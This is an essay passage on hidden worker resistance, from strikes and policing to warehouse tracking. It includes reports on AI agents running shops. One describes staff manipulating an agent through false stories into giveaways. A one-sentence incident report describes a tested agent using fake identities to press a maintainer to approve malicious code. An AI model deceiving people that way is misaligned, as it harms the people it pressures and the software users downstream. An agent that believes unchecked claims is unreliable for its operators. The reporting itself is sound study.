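In August 2000 Firestone and Ford announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres because the tread could suddenly separate from the steel belts and make the tyre blow out. Most of the recalled tyres still in use were on Ford Explorers. The American road-safety agency linked the Firestone tyres it was investigating to 271 deaths. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) examined whether a labour dispute at the plant in Decatur, Illinois, had contributed.

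In January 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30 percent lower pay for new hires. The union's contract ran out in April, and its members worked without one until they went on strike in July. The company hired replacements. When the union gave up the strike in May 1995, the company kept the replacements and took the strikers back gradually, so for months the two groups worked side by side. The union did not get a new contract until December 1996.

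Two other plants made most of the remaining tyres of the same size. The one in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union and no strike. The one in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike but hired no replacements. Krueger and Mas used claims for damage and injury to compare tyres from the three plants, and modelled the number of claims roughly like this:

expected claims = exp(*a* × Decatur + *b* × dispute years + *c* × Decatur in the dispute years + other factors)

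Here *a* measures what was usual for Decatur, and *b* measures what happened at all three plants in 1994–96. The other factors include the number of tyres made and their age. The remaining effect, *c*, was 1.48. Since exp(1.48) is about 4.4, Decatur's tyres from the dispute years led to 4.4 times as many claims as would otherwise be expected for that plant and those years. Complaints to the road-safety agency showed a similar pattern.

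This makes several other explanations less likely. Firestone's executives blamed the Explorer's design and the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended, but neither would explain why tyres that one plant made in three particular years did worse. Heat makes tread separation more likely, so Decatur's tyres might have done worse if Ford had sent more of them to hot states. But Firestone had also tested tyres in a laboratory at a controlled temperature, running them at increasing speeds until they burst. The Decatur tyres from the dispute failed about 17 miles sooner, other things being equal, although they had all passed the industry standard for their speed rating. *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2004), the published version of the study, also concluded that lower quality closely coincided with the dispute.

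The monthly figures don't fit well with many people's belief that the inexperienced replacements were to blame. Complaints were low for tyres made in the early months of the strike, when replacements were taking over much of the work. They were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and its usual workers were still making them. They were highest for tyres made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs.

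None of this shows that anyone made a bad tyre on purpose. The union said that supervisors gave returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines, and a person on an unfamiliar machine may do poor work however hard he tries. Inspectors may also have scrapped fewer bad tyres. One worker testified that supervisors told employees to pierce blisters in the sidewalls with an awl. "I protested it, but I done it," she said. The rise in early 1994 is better evidence that workers took less care, because it came before the strike, the replacements and the new shifts. But Krueger and Mas had to estimate monthly production from annual totals, and the monthly figures are noisy. The safest conclusion is that friction ruined some of the Decatur tyres, and that resentment was probably one cause of that friction.

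Krueger and Mas add that they could study these tyres only because so many had failed that the investigation made the company's records public. A dispute that did not harm quality would not have led to such a release, so this case does not show that every bitter strike leads to dangerous products. They cite research on an aircraft factory where labour disputes affected productivity only briefly, and on General Motors, where plants that took longer to negotiate contracts tended to have more cars fail inspection.

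Caterpillar is a second case where workers' grievances may have affected the product. Mas (2008), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, compared second-hand machines from its plants that had labour disputes with machines from other facilities. Buyers at auction paid significantly less for machines from the disputed plants, owners resold them more often, and appraisers gave them worse reports. Mas estimated that the lower quality cost at least $400 million in lost use of the equipment. Auction prices alone would be weak evidence, because buyers who had heard about the dispute might have distrusted sound machines. The frequent resales and poor appraisals make bad workmanship more likely, though appraisers could also have heard about the dispute.

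If the disputed plants did make worse machines, the work-to-rule that Scott described may be part of the reason. Workers can make a worse bulldozer by following an engineer's inferior procedure, without damaging anything.

### Police who lost their pay claims

*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) covers 383 arbitrated police pay disputes in 255 New Jersey towns and cities between 1978 and 1995. State law barred police officers from striking. When a town and its police could not agree on pay, each side proposed a percentage raise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Mas compared places where the police had won with places where they had lost.

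This comparison is much better than one based on three factories. The two groups of towns had similar crime and arrest figures before the rulings, and Mas could follow each police force before and after its own ruling. He measured their work mainly by clearances, the number of crimes they solved by making an arrest. After the rulings, the monthly gap between winning and losing towns grew by 15.7 clearances per 100,000 residents, or about 12 percent. Clearances rose by about 6 where police won and fell by nearly 10 where they lost. Some of the 12 percent may therefore come from pleased officers working harder, not just from disappointed ones holding back.

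Individual officers may have changed their behavior only slightly. The average town had about 21,000 people and 43 officers in the bargaining unit, so the gap was a little over three crimes a month, or roughly one crime per officer per year. A police chief would struggle to notice that an officer had made one fewer arrest, or to prove that the officer could have made it. Mas could detect the change only by combining hundreds of cases.

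The officers who lost had still received a raise. In those towns the police had asked for 7.9 percent on average and got 6.4. What mattered was how far the award fell below what they had asked for, and Mas's estimates for this imply

change in monthly clearances per 100,000 residents = 5.7 − 10.3 × *L*

where *L* is the shortfall in percentage points. It is zero when the police win. A shortfall of 1.5 points, which is about the average gap between the two offers, gives a fall of 9.7, close to what happened in the losing towns. Mas also applies the estimate to two unions that each receive 5 percent, one having asked for 6 and the other for 15, and gets a difference of about 90 clearances. That is much less reliable, because few unions could have asked for ten points more than they got, as the second one did.

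Officers seem to have chosen where to withhold effort. Clearances changed noticeably for assault, robbery and theft but not for murder and rape. People arrested after the police won were also more likely to go to jail than people arrested on the same charges after the police lost. This difference in jail rates comes from only 40 of the cases, but officers who had lost may have gathered less evidence or helped prosecutors less.

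The effect on crime is less certain. Mas reports that crime rose by 5.5 percent in towns where the police lost. It rose less where they won, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference may be due to chance. Clearances are an imperfect measure of good policing, since officers can make arrests that do the public no good. But suspects were equally likely to be convicted after wins and losses, so the extra arrests after a win don't appear to have been mostly of innocent people.

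### Harm without leverage

In each of these studies, people who had some reason to feel cheated, or who worked in a bitter dispute, did measurably worse work or took more from their employer. They may not have needed to coordinate. Greenberg's workers had no union, though they could have talked about stealing. The Firestone workers and the police did have unions, and officers who had lost arbitration could have agreed among themselves to make fewer arrests. Mas's data can't distinguish such an agreement from officers each deciding individually to do less.

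Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the disputes, including motorists, buyers of second-hand Caterpillar machines and New Jersey residents who reported burglaries. Krueger and Mas estimate that 35 of the 67 fatal accidents linked to the tyres they studied would not have happened without the extra defects at Decatur during the dispute over shifts and pay, and that these accidents killed about 46 people.

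The employers survived, and it is hard to find a case where poor work won the workers what they wanted. Greenberg's company restored full pay after ten weeks, as it had said it would. The New Jersey police kept the smaller raise because the arbitrators' awards were binding. Caterpillar was still the world's largest maker of construction machinery when Mas published an earlier version of his study, *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2007). Firestone's workers got a contract that took back all the strikers, but they used a strike and a worldwide boycott to get it. Bad tyres are unlikely to have influenced the company, because it did not closely monitor its injury and damage claims for safety problems until July 2000.

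The damage became public only then, too late to help anyone negotiate. Krueger and Mas report that the company's stock-market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion within four months and that it replaced its top managers. In December 2001 it closed the Decatur plant. Disguise protects workers who hold back effort, as Scott argues, but it also makes holding back less useful as a threat. An employer who doesn't know that workers are holding back, or what they want, has no reason to offer them anything to stop.

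### Why the numbers don't apply to slaves

These results cannot fill the gap in the plantation records by showing, for example, that resentful slaves picked 12 percent less cotton than they could. Mas measured the difference between winners and losers after a ruling, not how far either group fell short of its best, and both may have been holding back effort all along. His figure, like a picking book, therefore doesn't show how much more people could have done.

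Officers who made fewer arrests were also unlikely to suffer for it, while slaves who picked less than usual could expect a whipping. Fear may have made slaves hold back less than the police did, or hide it better. Slaves also could not quit, as twelve of the badly treated workers at Greenberg's plant did, nearly a quarter of them. If those twelve had been unable to leave, they might have stolen more, or kept quiet for lack of another job.

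The value of a good explanation is even harder to apply to slavery. The company president in Greenberg's study could plausibly tell his workers that everyone was taking the same pay cut for ten weeks and would then return to normal pay, but a slaveholder could not honestly say anything similar.

The idea that people compare their treatment with what they expected may carry over better. If Baptist is right that coastal slaves resisted larger daily tasks, the slaves may have seen those tasks much as the New Jersey police saw a raise that was smaller than expected. But the police could be disappointed even by a raise of more than 6 percent, because they had been allowed to ask for more.

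## Work run by software and dealings with AI agents

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, score or discipline work. Quiet resistance depends on employers being unable to tell how hard people are working, and algorithmic management threatens that. A New Jersey police chief could hardly have noticed that an officer made one fewer arrest a year, but a warehouse can record every item a worker scans and every gap of a few minutes between scans.

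### Inside Amazon's warehouses

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research into how warehouse workers respond to such software. Cheon read three online communities that Amazon workers ran for themselves, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. She could not watch anyone work, because outsiders have little access to the warehouses, and she thought a partnership with Amazon would have constrained her findings. Many people she approached turned her down, some because they didn't believe she was independent of the company. The study therefore relies on what mostly young workers who already swapped advice online were willing to tell a stranger. They may have been keener than their colleagues to outwit the system.

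Every item, shelf, container and worker's badge has a barcode. A picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, logs in by scanning the badge and then scans each item and its location. The software uses the time between scans to calculate a rate in items per hour. According to the forums, new pickers had to manage more than 200 an hour, and the figure rose to 420 in the busiest seasons. One worker said a manager would treat even 99.6 percent of the required rate as underperformance unless there was a good excuse. If someone scans nothing for several minutes, the system records "time off task". Another interviewee said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

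The record is less complete than it looks. Scanners can't track people who restock stations or clear empty containers, so somebody has to enter that work by hand. When a conveyor breaks down, workers' rates fall through no fault of their own. Like the entries in a planter's picking book, even an accurate rate doesn't show how much more a worker could have done.

Workers call their ways of getting round the system "tricks". To raise their measured rate, they may get out of a slow assignment, do quick items first to make up for slow ones later, or scan things in an order that makes the work look faster. They may also stretch a break by a minute or two, or use the short interval before the system starts counting idle time. Friends at neighbouring stations cover for each other by scanning items on each other's scanners so that no gap appears. Workers who misjudge the risk can lose their jobs.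 Amazon fired friends of one interviewee immediately after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in.

Scanning an item for a friend fits Scott's definition of everyday resistance because it reduces the company's claim on the friend's time. Escaping a slow assignment fits the definition less clearly, because the software gives the assignment to another picker, whose rate then falls, and Scott excludes gains made at a fellow subordinate's expense.

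### What managers still decide

A worker whose record shows idle time has to explain it to a manager, who can correct the record or issue a warning. The outcome depends partly on how well the two get on. When the system recorded an hour of one interviewee's work as a break, management accepted that it was a mistake, and the interviewee attributed this to their decent relationship. In Sedaka, Hamzah's good manners similarly brought him jobs and credit.

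Managers may also falsify the tracking data. One worker said that managers edited employees' records to hide hours that would have made the managers' own productivity figures look bad. This is a subordinate's accusation, and Cheon interviewed no managers, but the motive is plausible. If the accusation is true, managers practise false compliance towards their own superiors, and the tracking data those superiors see is less accurate than they think.

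Cheon and Erickson found that managers were the main source of unpredictability for their interviewees. They contrast this with ride-hailing drivers, who have reported more control over the people they deal with than over the machines.

### Trying to beat the rate

Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks into three kinds. In "active consenting-resistance", workers accept the rate as their goal and exploit the system's flaws to meet it. In "passive consenting-resistance", they keep up their rate but break a rule while nobody is looking, for instance by sitting on a case of water at a station without chairs. In "non-consenting resistance", they avoid the work altogether, for instance by hiding in the toilets or faking their location to clock in from somewhere else.

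Most of the tricks fall into the first group. Cheon and Erickson use Burawoy's idea of work games to argue that people who play to win have accepted the rules. Someone who cheats to reach 400 items an hour is resisting the software while consenting to the target. They think it unlikely that Amazon will try to stop the tricks, because it wants high rates.

That holds only for tricks that move more goods. A picker who avoids a slow route raises their own rate but lowers the rate of whoever gets the route instead, so the warehouse gains nothing. A worker who covers for an absent friend is hiding a small loss.

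"Consent" may also be too strong a word. The operators in Burawoy's factory had a guaranteed wage to fall back on, so chasing the quota was partly a choice, but an Amazon picker who ignores the rate can lose the job. Some workers clearly enjoy beating the system, and one described his method with pride, but people can also chase a target all day out of fear.

### From the break room to the forum

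In their 2020 review *Algorithms at Work*, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin called individual and collective resistance to control by algorithms "algoactivism". Cheon and Erickson found plenty of individual resistance at Amazon but little collective action. They suggest this is because the software scores each worker separately and the company watches for attempts to organise and obstructs them.

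Research on drivers and couriers describes a mixture of private tactics and shared knowledge. Food couriers rely on their social networks to learn how to choose jobs, hours and vehicles. Ride-hailing drivers, who can't see how the app makes its decisions, share stories and myths about it. Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman use the term "covert resistance" for drivers' acts that undermine a company's control and are hard to observe.

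If an app raises fares when few drivers are available, drivers waiting at an airport could also log off together, wait for fares to rise and then log back on. This would work much like the threshers' walkout in Sedaka, except that any driver who stays logged on can take the higher fare.

Warehouse workers have fewer chances to make such agreements because scanners and separate workstations keep them apart. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees rarely exchanged tips face to face and mostly learned them online. Tracking seems to have moved much of the hidden transcript out of the building, though friends at neighbouring stations still had to agree to cover for each other. In food distribution, the researcher Craig Gent found a small group of workers who understood each other well enough to slow down together.

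An online group also protects its members differently from a conversation behind a barn. Anyone, presumably including managers, could join the communities that Cheon read, so members had to hide their identities, as the Captain Swing labourers did. A trick can spread across the country in a day, but the company can read about it and change its software everywhere. Strangers also have little hold over each other. Rokiah's family could stop speaking to Samat, but forum members can't shun a picker for working too fast if they have never met.

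Cheon and Erickson suspect that workers did not tell them about some tricks that Amazon could have stopped, so their study may leave out part of the hidden transcript.

### Surveys of office workers

Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, has published two surveys with the research firm Workplace Intelligence on employees who undermine AI at work. The Star's *Survey* (2025) reports that the first covered 800 executives and 800 other employees of American companies that were using AI, and that 31 percent of the employees admitted to sabotaging their company's generative AI strategy. The second, according to Fortune (2026), covered 2,400 people in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, half of them executives. It found that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotage, and that the figure was 44 percent for Generation Z, the youngest adults at work.

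These figures depend heavily on a broad definition of sabotage, which included entering company information into public AI tools and using tools the employer had not approved. Someone who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot is breaking a rule, but probably likes AI and may be trying to work faster. According to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, only about one in ten respondents to the 2025 survey had gone further by deliberately doing poorer work, tampering with performance metrics or refusing to use AI. Among 800 employees, that would be about 80 people. Some of them may have refused openly, so even this smaller figure probably includes open defiance as well as everyday resistance.

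In a clearer example from the 2026 survey, some employees admitted to tampering with performance reviews to make AI appear less effective, Fortune reports. The act was disguised, and the motive might have been to save a job, to keep a bad tool out of the office, or both.

Writer has a commercial interest in the broader definition, because a finding that employees use unapproved tools helps to sell approved ones. It also benefits from making resistance look risky for employees. Its announcement of the second survey led with the finding that 60 percent of companies planned to lay off people who wouldn't adopt AI (Writer, 2026). Employees who believe this have a reason to hide their resistance, even in a survey, so one in ten could be too low. An independent survey with separate questions about bad work, refusal and unapproved tools would be much more useful than another combined figure.

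### A shop that gave things away

People can also take advantage of an AI system that is pursuing a goal of its own. In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to have one of its Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and try to make money. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The model, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves.

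Staff talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and later announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also lost money largely on its own, by pricing metal cubes below cost and by not accepting an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic suspected that being trained as a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to do what people asked.

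Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the shop's loss-making weeks. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent joined as chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But this executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite this executive.

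The improvement doesn't prove that the agents had become hard to fool. Anthropic had changed many things at once, and its staff had grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that the colleague himself had won the job. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

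These people were not practising everyday resistance. They didn't work for the shop, Anthropic welcomed their efforts to find the shop's weaknesses, and they risked nothing by lying to it. Their success is better evidence of how much people can get from an agent through persistence and a false story when it doesn't check what they tell it.

Agents can also put pressure on people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an agent the institute was testing with some safeguards off used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

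### Working for an AI agent

Andon Labs went on to put AI agents in charge of paid staff. It rented a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. It paid women $2 an hour less than a man it hired, according to SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right*. It also rewrote the staff handbook after security cameras showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour.

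In most other ways Luna was an easy boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that employees arrived late 27 times and that Luna always answered with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Kaia Rivera, an employee, called it probably the most lenient boss she had ever had and said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Luna's staff could simply ask for time off and did not have to plead illness like the threshers in Sedaka.

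In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee for lateness. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that this person had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, which puts the number of late shifts at around 23, adds that Luna suggested a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Headlines about an AI firing someone therefore exaggerate Luna's role, since humans prompted the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

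The shop lost money, but reports disagree on how much. Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, so one outlet may have confused the loss with the remaining balance. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense. But the rent was $7,500 a month. If it was paid from the same account, four months' rent would explain $30,000 of the loss, and the late arrivals probably cost little by comparison.

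Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm through an AI manager called Mona, and staff had to fix its mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona missed the bakery's ordering deadline several times, and staff had to buy pastries at a supermarket. One worker said that it would have been very hard for Mona to manage without someone there to put things right. If the baristas had worked to rule and sold only what Mona had ordered, they would have had no bread on those days.

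The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". They mocked their manager in public, whereas Uncle Albert had waited until no white person was looking before he laughed. They may have felt safe because Mona had so little power over them. At the San Francisco shop, at least, Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay and legal protections. Luna could recommend firing someone but could not stop their wages on its own.

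Although employees had little to fear from an AI boss, Ynetnews reports that some described working for one as "nauseating" and "disgusting". This is hard to reconcile with Rivera's account, though people can dislike an arrangement that suits them. There are too few employees to tell which reaction is more typical. Andon Labs also benefits from the attention, and much of what outsiders know about the shop comes from the lab itself. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market the company.

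A trial that compared an AI manager with a human one avoids some of these problems. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes how a company called Inspira and academics from three American universities divided participants into three groups, managed by a human, an AI or both. The participants included 26 of the 83 employees of a marketing agency. People with the AI manager planned their working day in advance 44 percent of the time and logged in on time 42 percent of the time, compared with 45 and 44 percent for those with the human manager. If the agency supplied all the participants, each group had only about nine people, far too few to show that the two managers were equally good. Someone could also plan the day, log in on time and then work slowly without affecting either of the reported measures.

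## Why small acts seldom became overthrow

Slaves, rice farmers, machine operators and warehouse pickers all withheld some of their work or produce, but the people above them usually stayed in charge. Scholars offer several explanations. Most resisters may have wanted only some relief, or may have thought that open revolt would get them killed. They may not have known that they agreed with each other. Those in charge may have been able to tolerate the losses, or found ways to reduce them. Small acts may even have kept the system going by settling disputes that could otherwise have grown.

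### Modest aims and mortal danger

Scott explains this by what people wanted and what they feared. He compares most everyday resisters to opponents of a law who find it easier to evade it, or bribe their way round it, than to change it. A peasant who manages to keep his grain has what he wanted and does not need to attack the government as well. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott writes that open political activity was "dangerous, if not suicidal" for most subordinate classes. Slave uprisings in the American South before the Civil War invariably ended in death, and he thinks this is largely why slaves preferred flight, pilfering and slow work.

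The two claims imply different behaviour when punishment becomes less likely. People who only want relief should take more of what they already take, and stop once they have enough. People who held back out of fear should start to claim openly what they had been taking quietly.

There is some evidence that fear held people back. Scott points to the Diggers, who publicly occupied land during the English Revolution, when a shift in power briefly allowed them to. In his chapter on infrapolitics, he also mentions two convicted deer-stealers who declared, when they were about to hang, that deer were wild beasts which the poor as well as the rich might lawfully use. They had nothing left to lose by saying so, and other poachers may well have thought the same and kept quiet. Their words suggest that fear kept people from stating their claims, but because the two men claimed only a right to the deer,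 they don't show that everyone secretly wanted to overthrow the government.

Modest aims can't fully explain why small acts seldom became overthrow. Scott himself notes that few ordinary participants in revolutions had revolutionary aims. If people who wanted only land or bread sometimes helped bring down a government, their modest aims can't be what stopped them at other times.

### How agreement stays hidden

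The authorities can punish one rebel more easily than a whole district, so rebelling is safer when many people join. Anyone thinking of rebelling would therefore like to know how many others would join, which is hard to find out when everybody hides what they think.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of hiding preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold because the true one is costly to state. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of it. Each person has a private view, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and chooses which side to support in public. The value of a public stand to that person is

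value of a public stand = reputation + integrity

Reputation consists of the rewards and punishments people receive for supporting a side, and it improves as that side gains supporters. Integrity is the satisfaction people get from saying what they believe, and it shrinks as their public position moves further from their private view.

The model leaves out how much a person would gain if the government fell, because one person's support will hardly affect whether it does. Revolt differs from pilfering in that everyone benefits when a hated landlord goes, including the people who stayed at home, whereas a thief eats the rice he steals.

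In Kuran's model, people with stronger objections to the government join the opposition first, and people with milder ones join as it grows. But when the opposition seems to have no supporters, even people who detest the government may stay silent. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, agrees completely with the opposition, but nobody says so. If people came to expect that the opposition had more than 15 percent support, it would grow until it included everyone, even if nobody's private views had changed.

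The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), how much could depend on a single person. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

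Suppose a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

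In general, the number of people acting at each step is the number whose thresholds were met at the step before:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Here *r*(*t*) is the number of people acting at time *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the number whose threshold is *r* or less. In the first crowd, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2, *F*(2) = 3 and so on, so the riot keeps growing. In the second crowd, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1, so the riot stops growing at one person.

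Concealment can also keep the first crowd from rioting. Suppose the person at 0 secretly steals grain at night instead of breaking a window. The person at 1 sees nobody act and does nothing, and neither does anyone else, although all of them would have joined a visible riot. Even if all 100 were secretly stealing grain, each would see 99 people who seemed obedient. Hiding protects them from punishment, but it also prevents them from learning how many others are resisting.

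This explanation works better between groups than within them. Neighbours share a hidden transcript and often know one another's views quite well. The women of Sedaka knew who in their own village was boycotting the combine harvester, but they broke other villages' boycotts without realising it. Rulers used informants, banned meetings and forbade slaves to read, which made it harder for such groups to find each other.

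### Evidence for hidden agreement

Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and sixteen months later he had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, also told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Khomeini's mistake is better evidence than the CIA's that Iranians were hiding their views, because he had every reason to look for signs of support, whereas the CIA might simply have misjudged Iran. Kuran later made a similar argument about Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), writing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chances of an uprising.

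Surprise alone doesn't prove that people had been hiding anything, because they might have changed their minds quickly. Kuran also cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and discontent. This counts against the idea that people revolt whenever they are miserable enough. It is consistent with Kuran's model, but also with people being too frightened to revolt.

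Kuran's model suggests another reason why peasants and slaves rarely overthrew those in power. The model weights people by influence, and Kuran notes that a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 peasants have 20 percent of the influence in a country, and 100 officers, officials and merchants have the rest. Even if all the peasants agreed, knew that they agreed, and openly joined the opposition, it would have only 20 percent support, and in Kuran's model it needs more than half to take control.

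Revolutionaries may try to reveal hidden agreement through violence. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to change what people believe about how much others oppose the government. Everyday resistance usually can't change these beliefs, because it succeeds by going unnoticed. Arson is a partial exception because it shows that somebody is angry, though not how many people share the anger.

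Granovetter's example may also make collective action look too fragile, since real people don't follow exact thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated people who occasionally acted too early or failed to act when their threshold was met. In groups of 100 with thresholds clustered around 25, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their thresholds exactly. When people made mistakes about 3 percent of the time, everyone in every group eventually joined in. Mistakes helped much less when thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, as in Granovetter's example, and the outcome remained very hard to predict in groups of only ten.

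Revolts by slaves and peasants were less common than this would suggest. If it applied to them, sooner or later somebody would have acted too early and started a revolt. But a simulated person who acts too early can stop again without harm, and everyone else sees what happened. A slave who struck an overseer too early might be dead before anyone joined him, and people on the next plantation might hear only about the punishment.

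### What a ruler can afford to lose

Resistance can be widespread without costing a ruler enough to threaten his position. Suppose the workers on an estate produce goods worth 100 a year, and the owner spends 60 to keep them alive and supervise them, leaving a surplus of 40. If they work slowly enough to reduce output by 15 percent and his costs stay the same, his surplus falls to 25. He has lost more than a third of it and will probably complain bitterly, but the estate is still worth running. The surplus disappears only if output falls by 40 percent. A margin like this may help explain why planters complained so much about slaves' work while slavery remained profitable.

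The same resistance would do much more damage to an owner with a smaller margin. If the estate cost 90 to run, a 10 percent fall in output would eliminate the surplus. Rulers should therefore be most vulnerable when something else, such as a war or a bad harvest, has already reduced their margin.

But owners and rulers can lose the surplus and still keep the power to command. An owner who can't make a profit may sell the estate, and perhaps the workers too, to someone who thinks he can. Governments can also run an economy badly and survive for a long time. Kuran reports that in 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock cited Albania and North Korea as examples of extremely inefficient regimes that tend to last as long as their leaders stay united. Albania's communists did lose power in the early 1990s, but only after other communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen.

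### How rulers adapt

The owner could respond to the lost output by hiring more overseers. If they cost 5 and reduce the loss from 15 to 5, he receives 95, spends 65 and keeps 30, which is more than the 25 he keeps without them. If they reduce the loss only to 12, he keeps 23 and is worse off for hiring them. A sensible owner therefore adds supervision only while it recovers more than it costs. Resistance that survives for years will often be the kind that is too expensive to stop, so its survival doesn't show that those in charge are weak.

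Poaching is a good example. Scott notes that people can take firewood from a forest much more easily than grain from a guarded granary, and that gamekeepers who met poachers were likely to be outnumbered. Poachers threatened gamekeepers, beat them and burned their cottages, often frightening them into doing nothing. Parliament responded with harsher punishment. The eighteenth-century Black Act made it a capital offence to be in the woods in disguise, even for someone who had taken nothing. A state that can't catch many poachers may still deter some by hanging the few it catches.

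Owners can also reward obedience. If a bonus costs 4 and recovers 10 of the 15 lost, the surplus rises from 25 to 31. The rice miller who offered an extra bushel to slaves who missed no work presumably hoped for a similar gain.

Some American slaveholders found that they could use enslaved people's desire to protect their families against them by threatening to sell them away, which cost the owners little. Schiller reports that more than a million people were sold out of the older seaboard states in the decades before the Civil War, and argues that some owners relied on this threat more than on the whip. In 1854 an enslaved woman named Delia wrote to Rice Ballard, who had refused Virginia's plea the year before. Her husband's owner had sold him to a man who planned to take him to the Deep South. Delia begged Ballard to buy him or find another buyer who would let him visit her.

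Rulers and landlords can also switch to taxes and rents that are harder to evade. Scott observes that a state can tax imported luxury cars at its main port much more easily than it can collect income tax from peasants or stop them smuggling grain across its borders. In Sedaka, landlords who demanded rent before planting no longer had to argue with tenants about a bad harvest. An owner may also respond to resistance by cutting workers' food when output falls, though he can't do this for long if they are already close to starving.

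Finally, the owner can replace the workers with a machine. Suppose a machine would leave him a surplus of 30 a year. While his workers give him 40, he has no reason to buy it. If they hold back 15, he gets only 25, and the machine becomes the better choice. They can hold back up to 10 before he would gain by replacing them, so in this case the price of the machine limits how much they can safely withhold. In Sedaka, however, resistance did not bring in the combines, because the boycott began only after the machines arrived.

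These adaptations don't always work. Overseers may steal, workers who receive bonuses may learn to ask for more, and harsher punishment may turn resigned workers into enemies. But if one method fails, the owner can often try another, whereas workers who resist separately and in secret can't easily plan a common response.

### Bargaining within slavery

Genovese credited slaves with more influence over their masters than this calculation implies, but he thought their influence helped to preserve slavery. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* he argued that Southern slaveholders ruled through paternalism, a relationship in which the master claimed to look after his slaves in return for their labour and obedience. Slaves came to treat what he provided as their right, and could pressure him when he failed to provide it. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's obituary, *Eugene Genovese (1930-2012)*, he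 thought paternalism both enabled and contained resistance, and gave slaves moderate bargaining power.

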